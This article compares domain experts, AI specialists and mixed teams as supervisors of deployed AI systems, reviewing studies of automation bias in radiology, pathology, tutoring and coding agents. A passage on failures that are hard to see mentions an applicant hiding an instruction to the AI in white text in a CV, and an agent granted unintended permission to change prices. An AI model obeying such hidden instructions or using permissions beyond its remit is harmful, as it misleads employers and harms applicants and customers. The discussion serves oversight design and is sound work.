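A company whose use of AI is limited by poor integration needs people who can connect its systems and keep them running. According to TechTarget, data scientists help develop models, but their involvement drops to 40% once a model is in live use, while IT operations staff and data engineers are involved in more than 60% of deployment and ongoing management. The company also needs managers with the authority to change procedures across departments.

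Forward deployed engineers can do much of the building, but they eventually leave. When the model later changes, someone has to rerun the tests and judge whether the new results are acceptable. If nobody on staff can do this, the company will have to call the engineers back every time it changes models.

If model capability is the limit, the company needs people who can recognise bad work and have time to look for it. It also needs someone who can measure error rates on its own tasks and use them to choose models, because models differ widely in how often they guess. For some projects, it may be sensible to wait for a better model.

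Domain experts are valuable under both views, but for different jobs. At the parts manufacturer, the employee with ten years' experience could spend the day explaining unwritten rules to the engineers, or reading the agent's letters before they go out. Ford's return to veteran engineers suggests that companies can underestimate how much they need such people.

A company can find out which limit it faces before it hires anyone. The experienced employee picks 50 past complaints and gathers by hand everything needed to answer each one, including what was said on the phone. An engineer then gives the model this material, and the employee grades the replies. If they are good, the company should spend its money on getting that information to the agent automatically. If they are poor, better integration won't make the project work. The test takes a few days and needs no new software, but 50 cases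 give only a rough answer, since 45 good replies would be compatible with a true rate from 79% to 96%.

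## Who should supervise: three views

Once the parts manufacturer's agent is answering real customers, someone has to watch it every day. The company could give that job to the employee who has dealt with those customers for ten years, to someone who knows how AI systems fail, or to both. The best choice depends on which failures the company expects and who can notice them.

### Domain experts first

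A language model can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If a payroll system gives an employee 23 days of holiday, the number looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that this employee should get 25. Those who favour domain experts as supervisors conclude that supervisors must know the work. The EDPS takes this view of some systems, such as those that look for disease in MRI scans or give mortgage applicants a credit score. It says effective oversight of these systems might require expertise in radiology or finance.

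Someone also has to tell the AI what a right answer is. Martinelli (2026) argues in *Business Applications Need More Domain Experts Than Developers* that the hard questions in business software are almost always about the business. In one example, a company calculates holiday pay differently for part-time staff who joined before 2015. If nobody writes that rule down, a coding agent will produce a program that runs without errors but pays some people the wrong amount. An engineer who checks the program against the written specification will find nothing wrong.

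Another argument is that someone has to answer for the result. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring manager who uses an AI system's scores of recorded job interviews to decide whom to invite. The manager must make sure that hiring follows discrimination law, and also deals with rejected applicants. Someone who can't judge an applicant would struggle to defend a rejection, however well they understood the model.

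Supporters also point to Ford. TechRadar's *AI has exposed the biggest knowledge gap in business* reports that Ford rehired 350 veteran engineers after AI and other automated systems failed to deliver quality work, and now uses them to train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. The article argues that AI can find patterns but can't explain why a process works or when to challenge it. Its author is chief learning officer at 360Learning, which sells training software and so gains if companies believe this. The Ford case also doesn't show whether AI specialists could have done as well, and reprogramming AI tools takes some AI expertise.

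The domain-first view assumes that experts who can recognise a wrong answer will still recognise it when an AI has just suggested it. The case of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, casts some doubt on this. The EDPS writes that the system's providers relied on oncologists to catch errors, but that many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. These doctors had plenty of domain expertise. However, more time might have helped them as much as more knowledge of AI.

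### Morgan and Martinelli on team make-up

Martinelli was replying to a post by Jeff Morgan. Both think that because AI agents now do much of the coding, the slow part of a software project is deciding what to build and judging what the agents have built. As Martinelli describes it, Morgan proposes a team of one subject-matter expert, who is responsible for the requirements, and two engineers, who review the agents' output and each other's work. Martinelli thinks business software needs two subject-matter experts for every developer.

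The evidence comes from Martinelli's own projects. A developer with good agents can implement a well-written use case (a description of one thing a user does with the system, such as requesting leave) in 15 to 60 minutes. In one project, two experts work with Martinelli as the only developer, and the team's only waits are for business decisions. In others, the developers know the business well and spend about two-thirds of their time clarifying requirements, writing specifications, talking to users and checking results. They spend most of the remaining third reviewing what the agents wrote.

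The dispute is about how much expert work each hour of development needs. Suppose it needs two hours, as in Martinelli's projects, and everyone works 40 hours a week. In Morgan's team, the single expert can keep the two engineers busy for only 20 of their 80 hours. In Martinelli's team, the two experts' 80 hours are exactly enough for the developer's 40. Morgan's team would be in balance if every hour of expert work created two hours of engineering, four times as much as Martinelli reports.

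A second reviewer explains only part of that gap. If another developer repeated all the development work in Martinelli's projects, the two kinds of work would take equal time, calling for a ratio of one to one. But these are one consultant's estimates from a few projects, and Martinelli sells training in writing specifications. Martinelli also accepts that technically heavy products, such as platforms and infrastructure, need more developers.

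One objection to having a single developer is that nobody checks that developer's work. To address this, Martinelli suggests automated tests based on the use cases and a senior developer who reviews code for several small teams. The experts would help decide which parts people need to review closely. A screen that only lists data is low risk, while a calculation of someone's pay or a rule about who can see it is high risk.

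These are sensible measures, but tests based on the use cases will have the same gaps. If nobody mentioned the staff who joined before 2015, no test will cover them. The shared senior developer is also a technical specialist who serves many teams, so Martinelli's proposal is less purely domain-first than it looks from the ratio.

The same is true of the experts. Martinelli says they need to know the business and write its rules down precisely, and that few people can do both from the start. A good pair of experts is therefore often one domain expert and one requirements engineer or business analyst. In such a team of three, only one person would be there mainly for their knowledge of the business, as in Morgan's.

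### AI specialists first

Faas and colleagues write that either domain experts or oversight specialists typically supervise AI systems. Ditz and colleagues say that anyone with the necessary skills could do it. Neither paper argues that oversight specialists should replace domain experts. Morgan's team, which is mostly engineers, comes closer, but software engineers who review code are also experts in the work the AI is doing. Any case for putting specialists first therefore has to draw on arguments made for other purposes.

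The best of these arguments is that someone who looks at one case at a time will miss many failures. In the hiring example, the system transcribes each applicant's speech and then scores the transcript. Poor audio causes more transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

Suppose the system wrongly marks down 10% of native speakers and 20% of non-native speakers. A manager who sees 20 non-native speakers in a year should expect four wrong scores among them, compared with two if the system were unbiased. But even an unbiased system would produce four or more in about 13% of years, so even a manager who spotted every wrong score couldn't be confident that the system was biased. A specialist with data on 2,000 such applicants would expect about 400 wrong scores instead of 200, a difference far too large to be due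 to chance.

Other failures are hard to see even when someone examines the affected case. An applicant could hide an instruction to the AI in a CV, in white text on a white background, and the hiring manager would see an ordinary CV. If the parts manufacturer accidentally gives its agent permission to change prices, the agent's letters to customers will not reveal the mistake until the agent changes a price. Someone who knows where to look can find the hidden text in the file and the mistake in the access settings.

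AI specialists can also serve many departments. A company that uses AI for hiring, invoices and customer complaints needs a different domain expert for each, but one AI specialist can break down error rates by group for all three. Banks have staff in a comparable role, who validate models that other people built.

Lastly, domain experts may be too attached to their own methods. Sterz and colleagues note that overconfident people override correct AI outputs, and that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. Experts may also have reasons to leave a bad system alone. The hiring manager in the example reports to a group leader and is responsible for filling posts quickly, so a biased score that saves time could be tempting. But a specialist reporting to the same group leader would face the same pressure. Independence helps with this, and a company can give it to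 either kind of supervisor.

The specialist-first view assumes that people can detect failures without domain expertise. This is often true of faulty permissions and of changes in the kind of data coming in. It is less true of drift in accuracy, because calculating an error rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. For head CT scans, that takes a radiologist or a record of what later happened to the patient.

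### Mixed teams

Gaube and colleagues are the main supporters of assigning real-time and systemic oversight to different people. They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that detailed answers required people who work with the system, technical experts, and people who know AI governance and ethics.

Some domain experts want this kind of help. After overseeing the AI that graded student tests, participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops asked for a clear account of their own responsibilities, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, and contact with other supervisors. They also preferred looking for errors where the AI was known to be weak to checking every test. An AI specialist with the results of thousands of tests is better placed to identify those weaknesses than a grader with only 41 tests.

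The hiring example shows how the two sides could work together. A tool warns the hiring manager if an applicant's interview has poor audio or transcription errors. The manager can then ignore the AI's score, assess the applicant independently and report the problem. A technician watches a dashboard that compares scores across groups of applicants, and can warn the others or stop the system. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness, and can also stop the system and suggest a solution.

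The manager and the technician have to keep each other informed. If the manager overrides ten scores without telling anyone, the technician won't know there is a problem. If the technician discovers that non-native speakers' scores are too low but the warning takes a month to arrive, the manager will turn down good applicants in the meantime. A useful report would identify the applicant, the system's error, and who has to respond by when.

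Each side may assume that the other is checking. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds in the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated supervisors. The technician and the compliance officer, for instance, can each stop the system at their own discretion, so either could see a worrying number and leave it to the other. The researchers found a similar risk in air traffic control, where oversight can fail if the division of responsibility between the controller and the controller's supervisor is unclear.

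Adding a second supervisor can let more errors through. Suppose one supervisor catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. Two supervisors who each catch 80%, independently of each other, together miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%. For the pair to do better than the single supervisor, each has to catch more than about 55%. The real threshold is probably higher, since two people looking at the same plausible output are likely to miss the same errors.

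The EDPS describes two ways to organise a double check. One person can review the other's decision, or both can judge the case separately without knowing what the other thinks. Separate judgments prevent the first opinion from influencing the second, but always take two people's time. Neither method covers problems that fall between two different jobs. To cover these, the company has to make one person responsible for each kind of failure and decide in advance what will make them act. It could, for example, require the technician to stop the interview system if the average scores of two groups differ by more than a set amount for a week.

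Mixed teams also need enough staff. A small company could ask one employee with some AI training to do both kinds of checking. But that employee would have less time for each, and nobody to point out what they had missed.

The division of labour has to change when organisations use agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a third position, "over the loop", to being in or on the loop. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. To supervise an agent this way, that person needs a record of its actions, because nobody can approve every step of a long task. An AI specialist would probably have to set up the record, and a domain expert would have to help decide what belongs in it. For the parts manufacturer, it should show which contract the agent consulted before it refused a refund.

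In-Mind argues that even discussions between computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and professionals such as doctors usually leave out experts in human factors, who study how people work with machines. Without such an expert, a radiologist and an engineer could design a careful system of checks that tired staff on a night shift would not follow.

### Which failures each side can notice

The table sorts some failures by who could notice them in the course of ordinary work.

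| Who is placed to notice | Failure | What reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain expert | A plausible but wrong answer in a single case | Knowledge of the work |
| Domain expert | A business rule missing from the specification | Experience of the exceptions |
| AI specialist | More errors for one group of people | Error rates by group, once someone has labelled the errors |
| AI specialist | Hidden instructions in a document | Inspection of the file the model received |
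| AI specialist | An agent with too many permissions | Access settings and logs |
| Both together | A sudden jump in the number of alerts | A chart, and knowledge of whether the patients or customers have changed |
| Both together | A slow fall in accuracy | Statistics, and expert judgments of which outputs were wrong |
| Neither | Good applicants whom the system rejects and nobody meets | Interviews with a random sample of rejected applicants |
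| Neither | Errors by agents that work faster than people can review | Limits on the agents' speed or powers, and checks of random samples |

The categories aren't fixed. A hiring manager who learns to look for hidden text can find it, and an AI specialist who spends five years in a hospital will pick up some medicine. But adding more people of either kind to the usual process won't reveal the failures in the last two rows. For example, an employer sees how well the people it hired do their jobs, but never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

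*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the problem of agents making decisions faster than people can check them. If a group of agents makes 2,000 decisions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, that person can check 480 in eight hours, or 24%. People who have to approve many requests in a row get tired and begin to approve them by reflex. They may stop forming their own view of the task and eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails, and the approval records will look normal throughout.

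### Facts that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about questions that researchers can test, such as whether experts are less likely than novices to accept wrong advice from an AI. If they aren't, the main argument for making experts supervisors fails, although companies would still need them to write specifications and label errors.

Who should supervise also depends on whether training in AI helps. If a short course makes radiologists much better at noticing a tool's mistakes, a hospital can leave individual scans to them and hire only a few AI specialists. If the course just makes them more suspicious of the tool, they will also overturn more correct results.

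It also matters whether either kind of knowledge still helps when the AI is better at the task than the person. In-Mind points out that organisations consider AI because it may outperform people, and asks how those people can know when to override it. If they can't tell, the expert who checks each output may do more harm than good. The specialist who watches overall results would become more important, but would need another way to identify wrong outputs.

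Finally, Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the domain expertise they need to supervise it. Such a loss would most weaken the domain-first view, but it would also harm mixed teams, because their AI specialists depend on domain experts to identify wrong outputs.

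## Whether domain experts catch and correct more AI errors

Most of the evidence on whether experts catch more of an AI's errors comes from medicine and software. Experts usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But in one experiment, even very experienced radiologists got more than half the cases wrong when given wrong advice. In another, trained tutors ended up less accurate than people with no tutoring background.

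### Directing a coding agent

Supervising an agent means steering it as well as checking the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them.

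The rating reflected expertise in the task, not the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python counted as an expert if they told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticed the unusual month-end case that the script got wrong.

The model also classified whether users achieved their goals. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic then compared sessions that matched on month, kind of work, subject, estimated value and broad type of occupation.

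| | Novices | More expert users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

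The sessions most relevant to supervision are those with an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user, because somebody had to work out what was wrong and change course. Experts went on to reach a verified success in these sessions almost four times as often as novices. Their real advantage may be larger. Anthropic points out that experts ran into trouble less often, so the problems they did have were probably harder.

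Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, and the step from intermediate to expert adds little. The division of labour between the user and Claude probably explains much of this. In a typical session, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An accountant who has Claude write a reconciliation script has to know the reconciliation rules and recognise a wrong total, but knowing other ways to write the script is less useful.

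Anthropic didn't test that explanation. Another is that most of the tasks may not require deep expertise, if more than 90% of intermediate users already achieve at least part of what they want. Such expertise could still decide the outcome of a few difficult sessions without changing the average much.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On the looser measure, the figures were 89% and 88%. These small gaps support Martinelli's claim that knowledge of the business is now the scarce skill in business software. They are weak evidence about AI specialists, however, because many software engineers know no more than other users about how language models fail.

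The study's main weakness is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A session that goes smoothly because the task was easy can make its user look knowledgeable. Novices may also be less likely to run tests or save their changes in a way that counts as hard evidence of success. That can't explain the whole gap, since novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require such evidence.

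Nor could Anthropic see what happened to the code afterwards. A novice who overlooks a serious bug and thanks Claude for its help can count as a success. An expert who finds the bug and runs out of time may not. Errors of this kind would make novices look better than they are. (Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and gains if people outside software believe they can use it.)

The study is decent evidence that people who understand a task get more out of an agent, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes they catch. Measuring that requires cases where the AI gives a wrong answer and the researchers know the right one.

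### Reading images with wrong advice

Someone who directs a coding agent can often run the program to see if it works, but a radiologist reading a mammogram usually has no such test and may not learn the right answer for months.

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. The radiologists had to place each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions they saw came from a simulated AI, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the accuracy for each level of experience:

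| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. A hospital therefore can't rely on seniority alone to catch a tool's mistakes. Moderate experience hardly helped, whereas in Claude Code competence brought most of the benefit.

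These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy after right and wrong advice. They don't include accuracy without advice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from skill at reading mammograms and how much from a greater willingness to disagree with a machine.

Experts also have to look at the right spot before their expertise can help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. More years of training won't necessarily fix this, because a radiologist who trusts the AI's negative result may never examine the area closely enough to use that training.

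Experience seemed to protect much better against AI errors in a small study of trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, some with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and others with a badly wrong one. The residents then recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan.

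The ten early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cases with cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were almost as accurate with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%). Their median confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, dropped from 5 when its estimates were right to 1 when they were wrong, while the early-stage residents' dropped only from 4 to 3.

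The most likely reason the trainees resisted bad advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the earlier experiment is that their task was different. The trainees read written descriptions of images, so someone had already identified the relevant features. If the text describes a lump with the typical features of cancer, a trained reader knows that a low risk estimate can't be right. On a real mammogram, the radiologist first has to decide whether those features are there, and a suggestion can influence what they see.

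The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and smaller errors would have been harder to spot. The residents filled in an anonymous online form unsupervised, so they may have had more time than on a ward, or looked things up. Each group had only ten people, so the result needs repeating before a hospital should rely heavily on it.

Residents didn't always act on the errors they caught. When the AI was wrong but residents put the case in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the treatment plan to match the AI in 19.4% of cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees were handing over responsibility for the decision.

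### How much pathologists rely on AI

Both of these experiments used made-up AI output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working model. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did it again two weeks later with the model's estimate on the screen.

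The percentage of tumour cells matters because one common genetic test needs at least 25% to be reliable. Rosbach and colleagues therefore scored an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 answers given with AI, or about 7%, someone who had been right without it switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. In 29 others, someone corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help.

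By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the average distance from the true percentage fell, from 13.6 points to 11.7 when there was no time limit. Both can be true because a small change near the 25% line can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a large improvement far from the line doesn't change the count.

The rate of automation bias among pathologists who were right and then saw wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because that figure's denominator includes answers where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, and nobody could show automation bias in those. But people's estimates vary from one day to the next, so a few of the 38 would probably have changed from right to wrong without any AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

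More experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's number. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the model fitted by Rosbach and colleagues puts those with over 15 years' experience about 0.18 lower than those with under 5. Only two participants had under 5 years' experience, so the estimate for that group is uncertain. The bigger problem is that the scale measures reliance on all advice, good and bad. Pathologists who moved less towards the AI's number avoided some of its errors but also lost some of its help.

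Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images, and they relied on the AI more for those. Time pressure didn't make them switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did, they were off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 for the other images. An organisation that gives its experts only a few seconds per case is probably wasting some of their expertise.

### When experts can't work out the answer themselves

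The advanced residents' ability to judge a case without the AI probably protected them. People who can't do that need someone else to tell them when the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a language model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The questions were hard enough that people choosing between two options in a preliminary test got only 47% right.

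When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a model with a good record far more often than one with a bad record (67% against 21% of the time). Without that feedback, they had no way of telling the two apart, and a model that had always been right persuaded them no more often (38% of the time) than one that had always been wrong (48%).

Experts can supply their own feedback only for problems they know. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, removed that advantage by asking 105 physicians, with an average of 13 years' experience, to treat an invented disease with an invented drug. An AI had labelled 30 of the 60 imaginary patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

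Regardless of label, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, one would expect about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 of the other 30 to recover. The AI therefore appears right to a physician who remembers how many patients in each group recovered. To find the mistake, the physician has to treat enough of the patients the AI advises against, then compare recovery rates among treated patients only.

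That is a statistical problem more than a medical one, so it seems to favour an AI specialist who looks at results in aggregate. Vinas and colleagues didn't test any AI specialists, though, and real physicians would bring knowledge of how a disease works. The experiment shows that being a doctor doesn't by itself make someone good at learning from evidence against an AI, but not that medical knowledge is useless when it applies.

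### Separating domain knowledge from AI training

None of the experiments above compares domain experts with people who know about AI. One study that might seem to help is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

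Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had learned to judge by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Then an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only AI advice and only the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves.

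The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both percentages include trials where the AI was right. For trials where it was wrong, the estimates are about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets differed from the public in too many ways for anyone to say what made the difference:

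- They scored higher on every measure of AI background, and almost twice as high on AI knowledge.
- They had military training and expected to use such systems in their careers.
- They were better at the task, with 77% right in the practice round against 52%.
- They took the survey in 2025, after the arrival of ChatGPT, while the public had taken it in 2022.

The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background and practice scores. What West Point teaches about when to trust a machine could still contribute to the gap, because the measure of AI background could easily miss it. That measure combines two quiz questions with people's own reports of what they had read, used and studied. Some evidence suggests that the teaching had an effect. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the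 public made almost no distinction (11.7% against 11.4%).

Domain expertise is an even less certain explanation. The participants were students rather than intelligence analysts, and learning to identify aircraft from three features on a guide takes a few minutes. Those with better practice scores may simply have paid more attention.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, but this measure seems unreliable. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy picture with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's first answer. Many of the people who "rejected" right advice would then have been right already. If the rates are accurate, the cadets avoided more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, as a supervisor should.

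A cleaner test would have four groups read the same scans with the same wrong suggestions, for example radiologists with and without training in AI, and non-radiologists with and without that training. Without such a test, the West Point result is compatible with either side of the dispute. Training in AI doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors, since wrong advice still misled physicians with AI literacy training in a trial that Sánchez reviews.

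### When experts reject good advice

A study of tutoring reports enough data to calculate *H* and *F*, the shares of wrong and right outputs, respectively, that a supervisor overturns.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first read guidelines that said effective praise is specific and refers to effort instead of talent. GPT-4 also judged each example, sometimes with an explanation, and was right 80% of the time.

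Averaged over the whole experiment, the tutors were wrong in 66.0% of the cases that the AI got wrong, and the non-tutors in 74.4%. Where the AI was right, the tutors were wrong in 19.5% of cases and the non-tutors in 13.1%. Overall, the tutors got 71.2% right and the non-tutors 74.7%. Those averages include a round in which nobody saw any advice. Leaving that round out gives these results for every 100 judgments:

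| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong suggestions corrected (out of 20) | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Right suggestions overturned (out of 80) | 14.5 | 8.6 |
| Errors after review | 28.4 | 24.5 |

The tutors corrected two more of the AI's errors than the non-tutors did, but they also overturned about six more of its correct answers. Both groups did worse than the AI alone, which would have made 20 errors. If people kept behaving the same way, the tutors would do better than the non-tutors only with an AI that was wrong more than about 42% of the time, and hardly any organisation would use such a system.

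The tutors had the training and perhaps the confidence of experts, but they weren't measurably better at this task to begin with, so their results don't show that experts make bad supervisors. Without any advice, they got 69.6% right and the non-tutors 71.4%, a difference well within chance. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. Some may have had their own ideas about praise, which counted as wrong under the guidelines.

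Confidence may matter most here. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgment, while novices follow poor advice without enough scrutiny. In that paper, an "expert" is anyone who rates their own expertise highly, with or without credentials. If people's confidence in their skill determines how much advice they reject, and their actual skill determines how well they choose which advice to reject, then the worst supervisor is someone with high confidence and little skill.

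*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams answering quiz questions with AI systems. Strong teams ignored too much good advice, weak teams accepted too much bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance. An AI's agreement also made teams less willing to change their answers. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up the right answer 64.5% of the time. If a company adds a second AI to help its experts, some of them will probably listen to whichever AI agrees with them.

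Experienced people don't always reject more good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* compared medical students and doctors diagnosing middle-ear infections. Its score for automation bias, where anything above 1 means that the AI pulled people towards the wrong diagnosis, fell steadily from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Its score for keeping a wrong diagnosis despite right advice also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68. The most experienced doctors were better both at rejecting wrong advice and at accepting right advice. Unlike the tutors, they had presumably seen thousands of real cases and learned the outcomes of many of them.

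### How much experience is worth

The value of an experienced supervisor depends on how often the AI is wrong. The mammography results allow a rough estimate of this value, if we assume that radiologists would react to correct and incorrect suggestions as they did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Accuracy of inexperienced radiologists | Accuracy of very experienced radiologists |
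| --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, as in the experiment | 61.7% | 71.3% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| 1% | 79.1% | 81.9% |

Domain experts' advantage shrinks from almost 10 percentage points to under 3 as the AI improves, because the two groups perform almost equally when the AI is right. This assumes that people keep checking just as carefully, which is probably too generous to both groups, since people check less carefully when a tool is rarely wrong. An advantage of 3 points could still justify a senior salary if the errors are missed cancers, but probably not if they are missorted invoices.

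Inexperienced staff also have more to gain from the tool. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, notes that correct advice helps junior doctors most and wrong advice harms them most. Keeping the tool from junior doctors would avoid that harm but give up the largest benefit. The study also found that AI raised emergency medicine specialists' performance on subtle cases by 42.6 points, so senior doctors who think they don't need help with such cases may be mistaken.

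This suggests choosing supervisors by how well they do the actual task with the tool they will use, rather than by job title or years of service. The accountant in Anthropic's example would pass such a test despite never having programmed, and many of the tutors would fail it. A hospital could give radiologists a set of old scans that includes some AI suggestions known to be wrong, and record separately how many wrong suggestions each radiologist corrects and how many right ones they overturn. The test has to be fairly long, because telling apart two people who catch 20% and 45% of errors requires showing each of them about 50 wrong suggestions. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, that means more than 160 scans.

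How the work is set up also affects how much an expert's knowledge helps. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues mention that several studies recommend having clinicians write down their own decision before they see the AI's. This makes the clinicians look at the whole image and form a view, and it records every change of mind. It takes longer than reading the AI's answer first, and it doesn't fully protect against bad advice. The West Point cadets all committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and bad advice still changed their minds about one time in twelve.

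## Whether training in AI makes better supervisors

Sánchez notes that medical experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. A hospital can't give its radiologists another ten years of experience, but it can send them on a course in AI. Whom the hospital needs to hire will depend partly on how much of the remaining bias such a course can remove.

Much of the most useful evidence comes from three randomised trials that researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), in Pakistan, ran with physicians. All the participants had already had training in AI, which makes the results relevant to employers who plan to train their experts but limits what the trials can show about training.

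### The Lahore trials

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 licensed physicians worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. According to LUMS, they had all spent 20 hours learning to use AI tools, including how to recognise when the AI is wrong. One group could consult the usual reference sources and OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the other had only the reference sources. Experts graded each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

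The physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. But GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they would probably have scored higher if they had copied its answers.

The physicians did beat the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. A physician who could tell these cases from the rest would have done better than the model or the average participant.

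The researchers then tested what happens when the advice is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had six cases and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendation for each one. Half the physicians got the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

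The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the errors lowered scores by 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of the physicians' top diagnosis from 90.5% to 76.1%.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but both groups saw sound advice in three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the physicians who saw them, those who looked at a flawed recommendation lost roughly 40 points on that case.

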